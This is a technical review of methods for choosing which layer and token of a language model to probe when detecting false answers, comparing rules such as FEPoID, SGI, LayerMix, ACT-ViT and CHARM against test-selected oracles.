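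### Seven rules for finding false answers

Wang and colleagues compared seven rules for picking the layer of a probe that detects false answers. They began with several guesses about why middle layers work better than the last one, each of which suggests something to measure. For example, middle layers might hold richer information, or they might have compressed away what the task doesn't need.

| Rule | What it measures at each layer | Layer it picks | Uses labels |
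|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | How evenly the hidden states spread over different directions | Highest | No |
| Curvature | The average angle by which the hidden state turns from token to token | Lowest | No |
| Validation loss | The trained probe's loss on validation data | Lowest | Yes |
| Relative gradient norm | The size of the loss gradient relative to the probe's weights | Highest | Yes |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | How consistent the gradients are | Highest | Yes |
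| Intrinsic dimension | The number of coordinates needed to describe the hidden states | Highest | No |
| FEPoID | The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension | The peak | No |

FEPoID, their own proposal, relies on intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower than the length of the hidden state. For example, points along a bent wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is one because each point can be located by a single number, its distance along the wire.

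To estimate it, Wang and colleagues use a method called TwoNN. For each answer, the method finds the distance r₁ to the nearest other answer and r₂ to the second nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points fill d dimensions locally, the share of answers with a ratio above x is

P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

In one dimension, half of the answers have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. A regression then finds the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios of the two distances.

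Across layers, the estimated dimension often has one peak in the middle of the model and a higher one near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects the meaning of the text, while the second reflects its wording, which returns as the model prepares to write the next token. They want the first peak, but small bumps in the early layers can look like peaks too. FEPoID therefore checks each candidate against the next w layers:

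1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer, using hidden states from the training and validation sets.
2. List the layers where the dimension has a local maximum, from first to last.
3. Discard a maximum at layer l if the dimension rises at every step from layer l+1 to layer l+w and ends higher than it was at layer l.
4. Pick the earliest maximum left. If none is left, pick the earliest one on the original list.

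Suppose the dimensions at layers 1 to 12 are 8, 11, 10, 12, 14, 17, 15, 16, 14, 13, 18 and 20, and w is 3. The first local maximum is 11, at layer 2. The rule discards it because the next three values, 10, 12 and 14, rise past 11. The rule keeps the next local maximum, 17 at layer 6, because the three values after it, 15, 16 and 14, are all lower. FEPoID therefore picks layer 6, whereas a rule that takes the highest dimension would pick layer 12.

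A longer window makes this filter weaker. With w = 7, the rule would discard layer 2 only if the values after it rose six times in a row. They don't, so FEPoID would pick layer 2.

### How close the rules came to the oracle

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Of the five question-answering datasets, CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA supply a passage with each question, and HotpotQA and TriviaQA don't. Two more, HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail, were for judging whether summaries were correct. Most datasets had 9,000 training, 1,000 validation and 7,400 to 10,000 test examples, but HaluEval had only 2,000 test examples. The table gives average test AUROC for probes that all read the last generated token.

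| Rule | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Curvature | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
| Validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
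| FEPoID | **0.7253** | **0.8531** | **0.6080** | **0.7711** |

On questions, FEPoID and validation loss were practically tied for Llama. They differed by 0.0003, far below the standard error of a five-dataset average, which is roughly 0.002 with test sets of this size. The differences on individual datasets were larger. FEPoID was 0.021 better on SQuAD and 0.013 better on HotpotQA, but 0.035 worse on TriviaQA. For Mistral, FEPoID was 0.007 better on average.

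Wang and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller Llama models. Across ten comparisons (five models with two choices of token each), FEPoID had a higher average on questions than validation loss in nine, with a median lead of about 0.002. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, at the last generated token, where FEPoID averaged 0.7061 and validation loss averaged 0.7105.

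FEPoID wins more clearly on the summaries, by 0.017 for Llama and 0.060 for Mistral. It came first on both datasets with both models, while validation loss ranked fourth and fifth of the seven rules. Part of the reason may be that loss penalizes badly calibrated probabilities, which don't affect AUROC, so the layer with the lowest loss may not rank answers best. The comparison omits the obvious competitor, which is picking the layer with the highest validation AUROC.

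All seven rules are compared with the same oracle, so the difference between two rules' scores is also the difference between their gaps. The oracle scores at least as high as the best rule, so the table gives a minimum for each rule's gap. On TriviaQA with Llama, the layer chosen by validation loss scored 0.7861, so FEPoID's score of 0.7516 was at least 0.0345 below the oracle's. Averaged over the five question datasets, FEPoID's gap for Llama was at least 0.007. Wang and colleagues also chart FEPoID's gap and find it much smaller than those of LID and EigenScore, two existing detectors that use the geometry of hidden states. Those detectors work differently from a trained probe, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

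FEPoID's practical advantage over validation is modest in this setting. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluating every layer takes too much computation, but in their timings, training and validating a probe at all 32 layers of Llama took about 30 seconds per dataset, compared with 10 for FEPoID. Both rules also need the hidden states of every layer. FEPoID picks the layer without labels, but training the probe still requires them. The advantage would matter more with far larger datasets, or if someone had to choose a layer before any labels existed.

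#### Where the window of seven came from

Wang and colleagues used w = 7 for four of the language models and w = 3 for Llama-3.2-1B. They say that they generally selected hyperparameters using the training and validation sets, but they don't say which split they used to choose w or why the smallest model got a different value.

The window size w probably matters little for most results. In their plot of AUROC against w, scores were stable across datasets, except that larger windows did visibly better on TriviaQA when the probe read the end of the first sentence. Choosing w from such a plot of test scores would use test labels indirectly, even though the rule's formula contains none.

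Wang and colleagues also got the idea for the rule from the two peaks they noticed in curves from the question-answering datasets, which they then used as the main evaluation. The summaries are probably a fairer test, and FEPoID did well on them.

### Reading the end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues propose an equally simple rule for choosing the token, which they call first-sentence truncation. The probe reads the last token of the first sentence instead of the last token of the whole answer. A short script scans left to right for the first period that ends a sentence, skipping periods in ellipses, decimal numbers, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr." and "U.S."

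This helps because language models often state the answer early and then keep writing. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated itself until it reached the 30-token limit. In another case, it said no, gave its reasons, and concluded that the answer was yes. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence.

When FEPoID chose the layer, the new token raised the average AUROC on questions from 0.7253 to 0.8752 for Llama, but only from 0.8531 to 0.8687 for Mistral. Other detectors improved too. Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the model is across several sampled answers, and its AUROC for Llama rose from 0.5820 to 0.7638 when it used only first sentences.

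For Llama, changing the token gained 0.15, while the choice between the two best layer rules made almost no difference. An oracle that searched all layers at the last generated token would probably have given an upper bound that was far too low, because none of its probes used the more useful token. A small gap to such an oracle can make it seem that little improvement is possible.

First-sentence truncation approximates the exact answer token without needing the reference answer or a second language model. But it depends on the answer being in the first sentence, and the prompts in this study asked for the briefest possible answers. If a model reasons for several paragraphs before it answers, the probe would read a token that comes before the answer.

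### A rule for encoders

Batra and colleagues studied which layer is best across 25 models and 13 datasets, with tasks such as sentiment, topic and sentence similarity. Most of their models are encoders, such as BERT, which turn a whole text into hidden states instead of continuing it. Encoders often have a CLS token whose hidden state serves as a summary of the text.

No single depth was best. In classification tasks, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 42% of cases, the middle third in 10% and the last third in 48%. Its location depended heavily on how the probe read the tokens. With averaged tokens, the best layer was in the first third 61% of the time, and with the CLS token it was in the last third 67% of the time.

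Their selection rule, the Stable Geometry Index (SGI), gives each layer a score without using labels:

G(l) = R(l) + C(l) + S(l) + P(l)

R is higher for layers whose singular values (the strengths of the main directions in the hidden states) deviate from a simple power law. C is higher for layers whose hidden states spread over many directions, measured with the same quantity as RankMe. S is higher for layers with no nearly empty directions and a high intrinsic dimension. P depends only on d, the layer's position as a share of the model's depth. It is proportional to d⁴(1 − d), which peaks at 80% depth. The rule rescales these measures across the layers of one model and picks the layer with the highest total.

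The main test covered 383 combinations of encoder, dataset, token choice and probe. Gains and gaps are in percentage points of accuracy, or of rank correlation for sentence similarity.

| Rule | Gain over last layer | Gap to best | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.285 | 0.517 |
| Effective rank (RankMe) | 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.238 | 0.428 |
| Last layer | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.235 | 0.389 |
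| Highest intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 3.89 | 0.154 | 0.347 |
| Oracle | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The oracle beat the last layer by 3.00 points and SGI beat the last layer by 1.20, so Batra and colleagues conclude that SGI recovers about 40% of the available gain. The real share is probably higher, because some of the oracle's lead is luck. One of their datasets, MRPC, has 1,725 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points at 85% accuracy. If half a point of the oracle's average lead came from luck, SGI would have recovered 48% of the remaining 2.50 points.

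A rule can gain less where its hit rate is higher, so hit rate alone is not enough to judge how useful it is. SGI picked a top-three layer in 61% of cases with the CLS token and 43% with averaged tokens, but it gained only 0.58 points with the CLS token, compared with 2.48 with averaged tokens.

SGI has no fitted coefficients, but its form still involved choices, such as which terms to square and whether to add or multiply them. Batra and colleagues tried ten variants on the same 383 combinations, and the published formula beat them all. This could mean that the formula is good, or that they chose it because it did best on these data. The closest variant gained 1.08 points, well within the published formula's 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.54. New models and datasets would be a better test of the exact formula. In a small follow-up, SGI again beat the last layer on average for each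 of four larger models.

The result also carries over poorly to decoder-only models, where SGI gained just 0.11 points over the last layer, with a remaining gap of 1.49. Batra and colleagues tested four decoders, each with at most half a billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions.

### Using a fixed depth

A simpler option is to probe every model at the same relative depth. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* gives some support for this in larger decoders. The table shows its true/false result for Qwen2.5 by model size, where error is 1 − AUROC. One pair of statements from this task, for example, differs only in which branch of the military a person served in.

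| Model size (parameters) | Best layer | Share of depth | Error reduction against last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

First-layer probes were close to guessing, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48. In every model, the error rose again after the best layer. The best layer's advantage over the last layer shrank as the models grew.

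It is unclear from the description of this experiment which data determined the best layer, so these results may be oracles selected on the test set. But luck can't explain most of the advantage. If the study used its main test set of 36,000 statements, one standard error would be about 0.002, and selection could add only a few thousandths. Which layer is best is less certain, since neighbouring layers may be almost as good.

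In its main experiments, the study tried only five layers in most models, at 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the model's depth, and chose among them separately for each random seed. Choosing from so few layers also leaves less room for the selection to inflate the score.

The best token depended on the number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* compared the last token, an average over the last 64 tokens, and a weighted average whose weights the probe learned. With 100 labels, the last token was best for all three model sizes tested, with an error 0.028 to 0.065 lower than the learned weights. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights were better by 0.025 to 0.046. Learned weights probably need more data because the probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to read them. A rule tested with many labels could therefore pick the wrong token when labels are few.

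A fixed depth of about 70% looks reasonable for this task and model family, but there is little evidence for using it on other tasks or models. In Batra and colleagues' classification tasks, the best layers clustered near both ends of the model.

### A good rule or a flat plateau

A small gap to the oracle can mean that a rule is good at finding the best layer, or that the layers perform so similarly that almost any choice would do.

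Suppose two studies both report an oracle score of 0.80 and a rule that scores 0.79. In the first study the average layer scores 0.70, and in the second it scores 0.788. The gap is 0.01 in both, but only the first rule has clearly found something. Comparing the rule with a random choice of layer shows the difference:

share of possible gain = (rule − random) / (oracle − random)

This is 0.90 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. The random score requires no new experiment, because the expected score of a random layer is the average over all layers, and computing the oracle already requires scoring every layer.

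A random choice is a weak baseline because it sometimes lands on the first few layers, where probes may do little better than guessing. A rule can beat it just by avoiding both ends of the model. A fixed middle layer is a stricter control because it shows whether the rule improves on a sensible default. Researchers have to choose that layer before they see the test scores, since picking the fixed layer that does best on the test set produces another oracle.

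The random-layer and fixed-layer controls work best together, because a rule must beat both to show that it helps. If a random layer does as well as the rule, the layers perform about equally well. If a random layer does much worse but the fixed layer matches the rule, depth matters but the rule isn't needed.

Hit rates can help identify a plateau. If 32 layers are equally good, any rule that doesn't use the test labels will pick one of the top three about 9% of the time. A small gap with a hit rate near 9% suggests that the choice of layer barely matters.

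Neither main comparison includes a random or a fixed middle layer as a control. The results of Wang and colleagues do show that the model's layers are not all equally good, because the signal-to-noise rule scored 0.12 below FEPoID on questions with Llama. But the middle layers could still be about equally good. EigenScore reads a middle layer and had a large gap, but it can't replace this control because it isn't a trained probe.

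In a partial test of FEPoID's choice, Wang and colleagues also trained logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the layer it picked and at the three layers on either side. Across the five question datasets, the six neighbouring layers scored an average of 0.022 lower than the chosen layer. The difference was only 0.003 on TriviaQA, where performance is nearly flat across these layers, and 0.046 on PsiLoQA.

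The PsiLoQA scores, however, fall from 0.885 at the chosen layer to 0.792 at the next one, then rise to 0.856. The test set has thousands of answers, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a drop at a single layer. Unstable probe training seems more likely, in which case part of FEPoID's apparent precision on this dataset could come from badly trained probes at a few neighbouring layers. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help to check this.

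Batra and colleagues compare SGI with one fixed rule, the last layer, and SGI beats it. SGI's Hit@3 of 0.517 is about twice the random rate for a 12-layer model. But the formula's depth term, used alone, would always pick a layer about 80% of the way through the model, and the comparison doesn't include a score for that fixed rule. Removing the depth term lowered the gain from 1.20 to 0.73 points, so depth alone may account for a good part of the result.

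They also found a likely plateau in scores across layers. In 24 multiple-choice tests of decoders that read the CLS position, the best layer was in the first third of the model less than half the time, but that third always contained a layer that scored within 0.01 of the best. Some of these small models may have been scoring at chance at every layer, which would also produce a plateau. On such a task, a rule could have a tiny gap even though no layer contained information the probe could use.

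## Detectors that read many positions and can exceed the oracle

The oracle doesn't bound multi-position detectors, which combine hidden states from several layers or tokens, because its grid doesn't include them. Several recent ones score higher than the oracle, though some of the leads are small and some depend on how the comparison is set up.

### Why combining positions can help

Evidence about an answer may be spread over several layers. Suppose k probes each have an AUROC of A, and the scores of each probe follow normal curves of the same width for false and true answers. The average of the k scores then has

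AUROC of the average = Φ( z · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) ) )

Here z is the number for which Φ(z) = A, and c is the correlation between two probes' scores among answers with the same label. Averaging helps only to the extent that the probes make different mistakes. Two probes at 0.80 that make unrelated mistakes (c = 0) reach 0.883 when averaged. If c is 0.9, they reach only 0.806, and five such probes reach 0.810.

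The evidence may also be at a different token in each answer. Suppose it is at token 1 in half of the true answers and half of the false ones, and at token 2 in the rest. At the token with the evidence, a probe gives false answers a score of 1 and true answers 0. At the other token, it gives every answer 0.5. Either probe alone has an AUROC of 0.875, because a quarter of the false-true pairs are ties, which count as half. The oracle is therefore 0.875. But the sum of the two scores is 1.5 for every false answer and 0.5 for every true one, so its AUROC is 1.

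The bound also depends on how the researcher trained the probes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that logistic probes at the oracle layer averaged 0.935 with ordinary regularization and 0.957 with a penalty a thousand times as strong. Both versions read only one position, so a ceiling of 0.935 would have been too low even for linear probes that read a single position. Using a small neural network instead of a linear probe made almost no difference, with scores at the same layer staying within 0.002 of each other in nine combinations of model and dataset.

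### ACT-ViT

Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented a detector called ACT-ViT at NeurIPS 2025. It treats the hidden states of an answer as an image, with layers and tokens as the height and width. The few thousand numbers in each hidden state replace the red, green and blue values of a pixel. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, two of its developers, Fabrizio and Guy, ask why a detector should use one fragment of a model's internal state when so much more is available.

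One reason is size. The hidden states of a 512-token answer from a 50-layer model take up about 0.2 GB. ACT-ViT reduces them in three steps:

1. Pooling divides the layers into eight blocks and keeps the largest value of each hidden-state component within a block. In a 32-layer model, each block covers four layers. The token axis has room for 100 tokens.
2. A linear adapter, which is a matrix learned separately for each language model, converts the pooled hidden states to a common length.
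3. A vision transformer, a network designed for images, cuts the resulting grid into patches, keeps track of where each patch came from, and combines them into one score.

The adapter and the transformer are trained together. The adapters convert every model's hidden states to the same length, so one transformer can learn from several language models at once.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using five datasets for each model: TriviaQA, HotpotQA with supporting documents, HotpotQA without them, IMDB (deciding whether a film review is positive), and Movies (questions about which actor played a role). Each of the 15 model-dataset pairs had 10,000 training examples, a fifth of them set aside for validation, and 10,000 test examples (7,857 for Movies).

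#### No position works for every model

The heat maps of test AUROC for every layer at the first three and last three answer tokens show why a fixed position is a problem. On Movies, the best layers were near the middle of Mistral and Llama but at the end of Qwen. The best tokens were at the start of Mistral's answers and at the end of Llama's and Qwen's.

Mistral's best position was layer 14 at the first token. At that position, scores for Llama and Qwen were about 0.07 lower than at each model's own best position. Each best position is an oracle chosen on the test set, but the standard error with this many answers is only about 0.005, so luck can't explain most of the difference.

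#### Comparison with a partial oracle

Bar-Shalom and colleagues chose the layer, token and regularization strength of their main single-position baseline, Probe[\*], on validation data, so it is not an oracle. They also report a separate probe for each of the six tokens, with the layer and regularization strength again chosen on validation data. Taking the highest of these six test scores gives a partial oracle, because only the token is chosen on the test set.

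The last two columns show ACT-ViT trained only on the dataset in that row, as the probes were, and ACT-ViT trained on all 15 datasets together.

| Model and dataset | Validation-selected probe | Partial oracle | ACT-ViT, one dataset | ACT-ViT, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 0.7988 | 0.8269 | 0.8362 | 0.8433 |
| Mistral, Movies | 0.7487 | 0.7559 | 0.7879 | 0.7963 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA with documents | 0.6680 | 0.6680 | 0.6580 | 0.7023 |
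| Mistral, IMDB | 0.9761 | 0.9761 | 0.9759 | 0.9703 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.7995 | 0.7995 | 0.8337 | 0.8428 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.7971 | 0.7971 | 0.8127 | 0.8273 |
| Llama, Movies | 0.8361 | 0.8361 | 0.8323 | 0.8481 |
| Llama, HotpotQA with documents | 0.7056 | 0.7056 | 0.6997 | 0.7230 |
| Llama, IMDB | 0.9358 | 0.9358 | 0.9371 | 0.9412 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.8109 | 0.8109 | 0.8426 | 0.8558 |
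| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.8057 | 0.8057 | 0.8803 | 0.8762 |
| Qwen, Movies | 0.9322 | 0.9322 | 0.9459 | 0.9508 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA with documents | 0.7501 | 0.7501 | 0.7644 | 0.7826 |
| Qwen, IMDB | 0.9376 | 0.9376 | 0.9471 | 0.9622 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.8708 | 0.8708 | 0.9101 | 0.9101 |

The partial oracle beats the validation-selected probe in only two of the 15 cases, both with Mistral. One of these, HotpotQA, is uncertain because a later table in the preprint gives the probe 0.8269, the same as the partial oracle. That table also gives the probe 0.8013 instead of 0.8109 for Llama on TriviaQA. With either set of figures, the partial oracle is ahead in two cases, and its average lead over all 15 is at most 0.0024. Validation data were therefore nearly as good as test labels for choosing among these six tokens.

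Bar-Shalom and colleagues calculate ACT-ViT's improvement from the higher figure in each row, which makes the comparison harder for their own method. Trained on all datasets, ACT-ViT beats the partial oracle in 14 of 15 cases, with an average lead of 0.028. Averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, it leads in 13 cases, because its score for Llama on IMDB falls to 0.9357, practically a tie.

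A full oracle would also use the test labels to choose the layer, so it could score somewhat higher than the partial one. With about 10,000 test answers, luck alone should add no more than a few thousandths, but the gain could be larger if the layer chosen on the validation data was a poor one. Most of the leads probably exceed this gain, but the lead for Llama on Movies may not, since it averages only 0.004 over the three seeds.

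#### Where the lead comes from

When ACT-ViT is trained on a single dataset, as the oracle's probes are, it beats the partial oracle in 11 of 15 cases, by 0.017 on average. That is about 60% of its lead when trained on all 15 datasets. The rest of the lead comes from training on the other 14.

Another experiment tests transfer from other models more directly. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on two of the language models, froze its transformer, and fitted only a new adapter for the third model, separately on each dataset. The resulting detector beat the validation-selected probe in 13 of 15 cases. An oracle that selects among probes trained on a single dataset gets no benefit from other models' data, so its score is not an upper bound for a detector trained on that data.

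Reading more positions isn't enough by itself to beat a single probe. As a control, Bar-Shalom and colleagues replaced the vision transformer with an ordinary neural network that received all the pooled hidden states as one long list. It beat the validation-selected probe only for Qwen on HotpotQA, whether they trained it on one dataset or on all 15. The network received far more information than any single probe, but it also had far more weights to fit from the same number of answers.

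Some of ACT-ViT's lead may come from better tokens rather than from combining several. It can read 100 tokens of an answer, while the oracle's grid has only the first three and the last three. The exact answer token, which Orgad and colleagues found so useful, often lies between them. On TriviaQA with Mistral, ACT-ViT scores 0.84 without being given that token's position, and Orgad and colleagues got 0.85 with a linear probe that was given it. The similar scores suggest that part of ACT-ViT's advantage is finding the right token, although the two studies aren't directly comparable, since their probes at the last token scored 0.77 and 0.71.

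The largest lead, 0.07, is for Qwen on HotpotQA. The six single-token probes all score between 0.787 and 0.806 there, so no token in the grid stands out. ACT-ViT still scored about 0.86 when Bar-Shalom and colleagues pooled the hidden states much more coarsely, to four layers by 20 tokens, so it didn't need precise layer and token positions to detect what the probes missed.

### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues combine layers in a much simpler way. Their method, LayerMix, uses the same linear probes as the oracle and reads only the last token:

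1. Score a regularized logistic probe at every layer by five-fold cross-validation.
2. Take the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Train one probe at each of these layers on the full training set.
4. Average the five predicted probabilities.

The five layers are usually consecutive. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they were layers 17 to 21.

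The main experiments used three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The models read prewritten true and false answers instead of generating their own, and the probe has to tell them apart. The table shows the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Layers it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer probe | 1 | 0.918 |
| Cross-layer attention probing | All | 0.928 |
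| Middle-layer probe | 1 | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers' probes | All | 0.944 |
| Oracle-layer probe | 1 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 5 | 0.954 |

LayerMix beats the oracle by 0.002, a statistically significant difference in six of the nine combinations. In a wider test of 25 models with up to 70 billion parameters, it matched or beat the oracle in 72 of 75 cases. Averaging five probes therefore helps quite consistently, but only slightly. In the formula for averages, a rise from 0.952 to 0.954 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97 between the layers' scores, so probes on neighbouring layers make nearly the same errors.

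#### How Lee and colleagues chose the oracle layer

Lee and colleagues don't say exactly how they chose the oracle layer. Their plot of AUROC by layer marks the best layer for each dataset and shows the variation over cross-validation folds. In a table of results for different numbers of layers, they call the single layer chosen by cross-validation the oracle. They therefore seem to have used the same folds to choose the layer and to score it.

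This would make it a test-selected oracle, but the datasets have 4,135 to 20,000 examples, so the selection should inflate its score only slightly. If 32 equally good layers had errors correlated at 0.9, the inflation would be about 0.001 to 0.002. LayerMix's real advantage over the best layer could then be a little larger than the reported 0.002.

Other uncertainties are at least as large as the 0.002 lead over the oracle. The oracle score for Llama on TruthfulQA is 0.937 in one table and 0.939 in another. Lee and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a stricter protocol, using an inner cross-validation to choose the layers and an outer one to compute the scores, and the results changed by up to 0.010. They call this negligible, and it is for most purposes, but it is five times the lead over the oracle.

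If the single layer chosen by cross-validation does score 0.952, most of LayerMix's benefit comes from the cross-validation rather than the averaging. A researcher who picked one layer this way would also not need the test labels, and would lose only 0.002. Averaging may still be worthwhile, since training the extra probes takes only about five seconds.

#### Answers to the same question in different folds

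Lee and colleagues describe their folds as stratified, meaning each fold has the same mix of true and false answers. They don't mention keeping all answers to one question in the same fold. TruthfulQA supplies about five answers per question here, and some are close to paraphrases. If one version of a false answer is in the training folds and another in the test fold, the probe may recognize the second version without having learned anything general about false answers.

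The split could also lower the scores, because a probe that learned to associate a topic with true answers would misclassify a false answer on the same topic in the test fold. Either way, the effect should be similar for LayerMix and the oracle, so it casts more doubt on the level of 0.95 than on the difference between them. Putting every answer to a question in the same fold would avoid the problem.

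The high scores may not extend to answers a model writes itself. In a pilot with 817 such answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues reused the direction that separates true from false ready-made answers. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

### Reading every layer without beating the oracle

The cross-layer attention probe in the LayerMix table reads every layer, including the best one, yet it scores 0.024 below the oracle and 0.013 below a probe at the middle layer. The method comes from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025). It reduces the last token's hidden state at each layer to 128 numbers, treats the layers as a sequence, and uses a small transformer to learn which layers matter for each answer.

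Lee and colleagues ran the official code on the same hidden states as their own method, but with three folds instead of five, so the attention probe learned from two-thirds of the data while the others learned from four-fifths. The attention probe was also designed for answers that the model generates. The result shows that a flexible detector can do worse than a simple probe, but it doesn't show that the method is poor in the setting Suresh and colleagues built it for.

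In that setting, the attention probe beat a linear probe at the last layer for all five language models, by 0.001 to 0.025 on average over the datasets. But the last layer is a weak baseline. It scored 0.034 below the oracle layer in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, so a lead of up to 0.025 over it is little evidence about whether the attention probe exceeds the single-position ceiling.

Suresh and colleagues also tried simpler ways of combining the layers of Llama-7B. A linear classifier on the shortened hidden states of all layers, joined end to end, scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google). Taking the largest value of each component over all layers scored only 0.774 and 0.829. The attention probe scored 0.820 and 0.866, so it did no better than the linear classifier on questions from the same source as the training data.

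### Attention graphs

A detector can also use information that hidden-state probes don't receive. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, use attention scores, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Their detector, CHARM, represents the prompt and answer as a graph of tokens, connecting two tokens if the attention score between them exceeds 0.05 in any part of the model. CHARM then combines information from connected tokens and uses the result to score either individual tokens or the whole answer.

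In their main results, Frasca and colleagues compare CHARM with logistic probes at layers 24, 28 and 32, not with an oracle over all layers and tokens. Taking the best of these probes on the test set gives an oracle with only three options. They test two versions of CHARM, one that uses only attention and one that also receives the hidden states of layer 24.

| Dataset | Best of three probes | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and layer 24 |
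|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN (news summaries) | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Movies | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| WinoBias (gender bias) | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Math | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

Each version beats the best probe on three of the five datasets. Choosing the better version for each dataset gives a win on all five and an average lead of 0.026, but this choice again uses the test scores. With one version for all datasets, the average lead is 0.003 for attention only and 0.011 for attention with layer 24.

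Attention alone did better on the two datasets where the prompt includes a document, possibly because a model that makes something up in those cases is paying too little attention to the document. A user could choose the version based on whether the prompt includes a document, or on validation data, without looking at the test labels.

On Natural Questions and CNN, the version with layer 24 scored lower than a plain probe at layer 24, even though it received the same hidden states plus the attention scores. Frasca and colleagues suggest that this version learned accidental patterns in the training data. On Movies, attention alone beat the probes by 0.033. The small oracle can't bound that result because none of its probes received attention scores.

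### Interpreting a score above or below the oracle

A score above the oracle is strong evidence that a detector is better than any single position in the grid. The oracle is, on average, at least as high as the true ceiling, so it already favours the single-position probes. Let D be the detector's true AUROC and D_test its score on the test set. If nobody used the test labels to design or tune the detector, then over many test sets

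average of (D_test − oracle) ≤ D − true ceiling

The reported lead over the oracle therefore tends to understate the true lead. A lead on a single test set could still be luck, so the researcher should check whether it is larger than the sampling error of the difference between the two scores. This error is usually smaller than the error of either score, because both methods are tested on the same hard and easy answers.

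The argument fails if the researcher tried ten detectors on the test set and reported the best one, because the detector's score is then also inflated by selection.

Even a real lead doesn't show that different positions contain different evidence. Each probe's weights depend partly on which answers happened to be in the training set, and averaging several probes cancels some of this noise. LayerMix could gain 0.002 this way even if all five layers held the same information. To check, a researcher could train five probes at the best layer on different random samples of the training data and average them. If the gain was the same, combining layers would not be needed to explain it.

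A score below the oracle is harder to interpret. Chance may have inflated the oracle's score, the detector may be badly trained, or the other positions may add nothing useful. For example, suppose 192 positions all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and are tested on 200 answers, with errors correlated at 0.9. The oracle then averages 0.827. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.82 is better than every one of those positions, but its expected score is still 0.007 below the oracle's.

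For Mistral on IMDB, ACT-ViT scored 0.006 below the partial oracle when trained on all datasets, but only 0.0002 below it when trained on IMDB alone. Selecting the token on validation data gave the same token as selecting it on the test labels, so the 0.006 gap didn't come from a lucky choice of token. Training on the other datasets probably made ACT-ViT slightly worse at a task where a single token already gave 0.976.

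### Control tasks and what the model encodes

A detector may flag an answer because the language model already represented it as false, or because the detector computed this from other information in the hidden states. The difference matters for claims about what the model represents, but not for someone who only wants to catch false answers. The two cases are harder to tell apart when the detector is a larger network than when it is a linear probe.

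In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to help with this problem. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label and uses it wherever the word appears. For example, every "dog" might be labelled a verb. The language model's training doesn't depend on these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A high score on the real task is stronger evidence that the language model encodes the real labels if the same kind of probe does badly on the control task.

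A similar test would be useful for multi-position detectors. It would give each distinct answer, such as "Hartford", a random label, keep that label the same in the training and test sets, and train both a single-position probe and ACT-ViT to predict it. If ACT-ViT learned these labels much more easily, its lead on the real task could partly come from memorizing which answers tend to be wrong. If both did equally badly, this explanation would be less likely.

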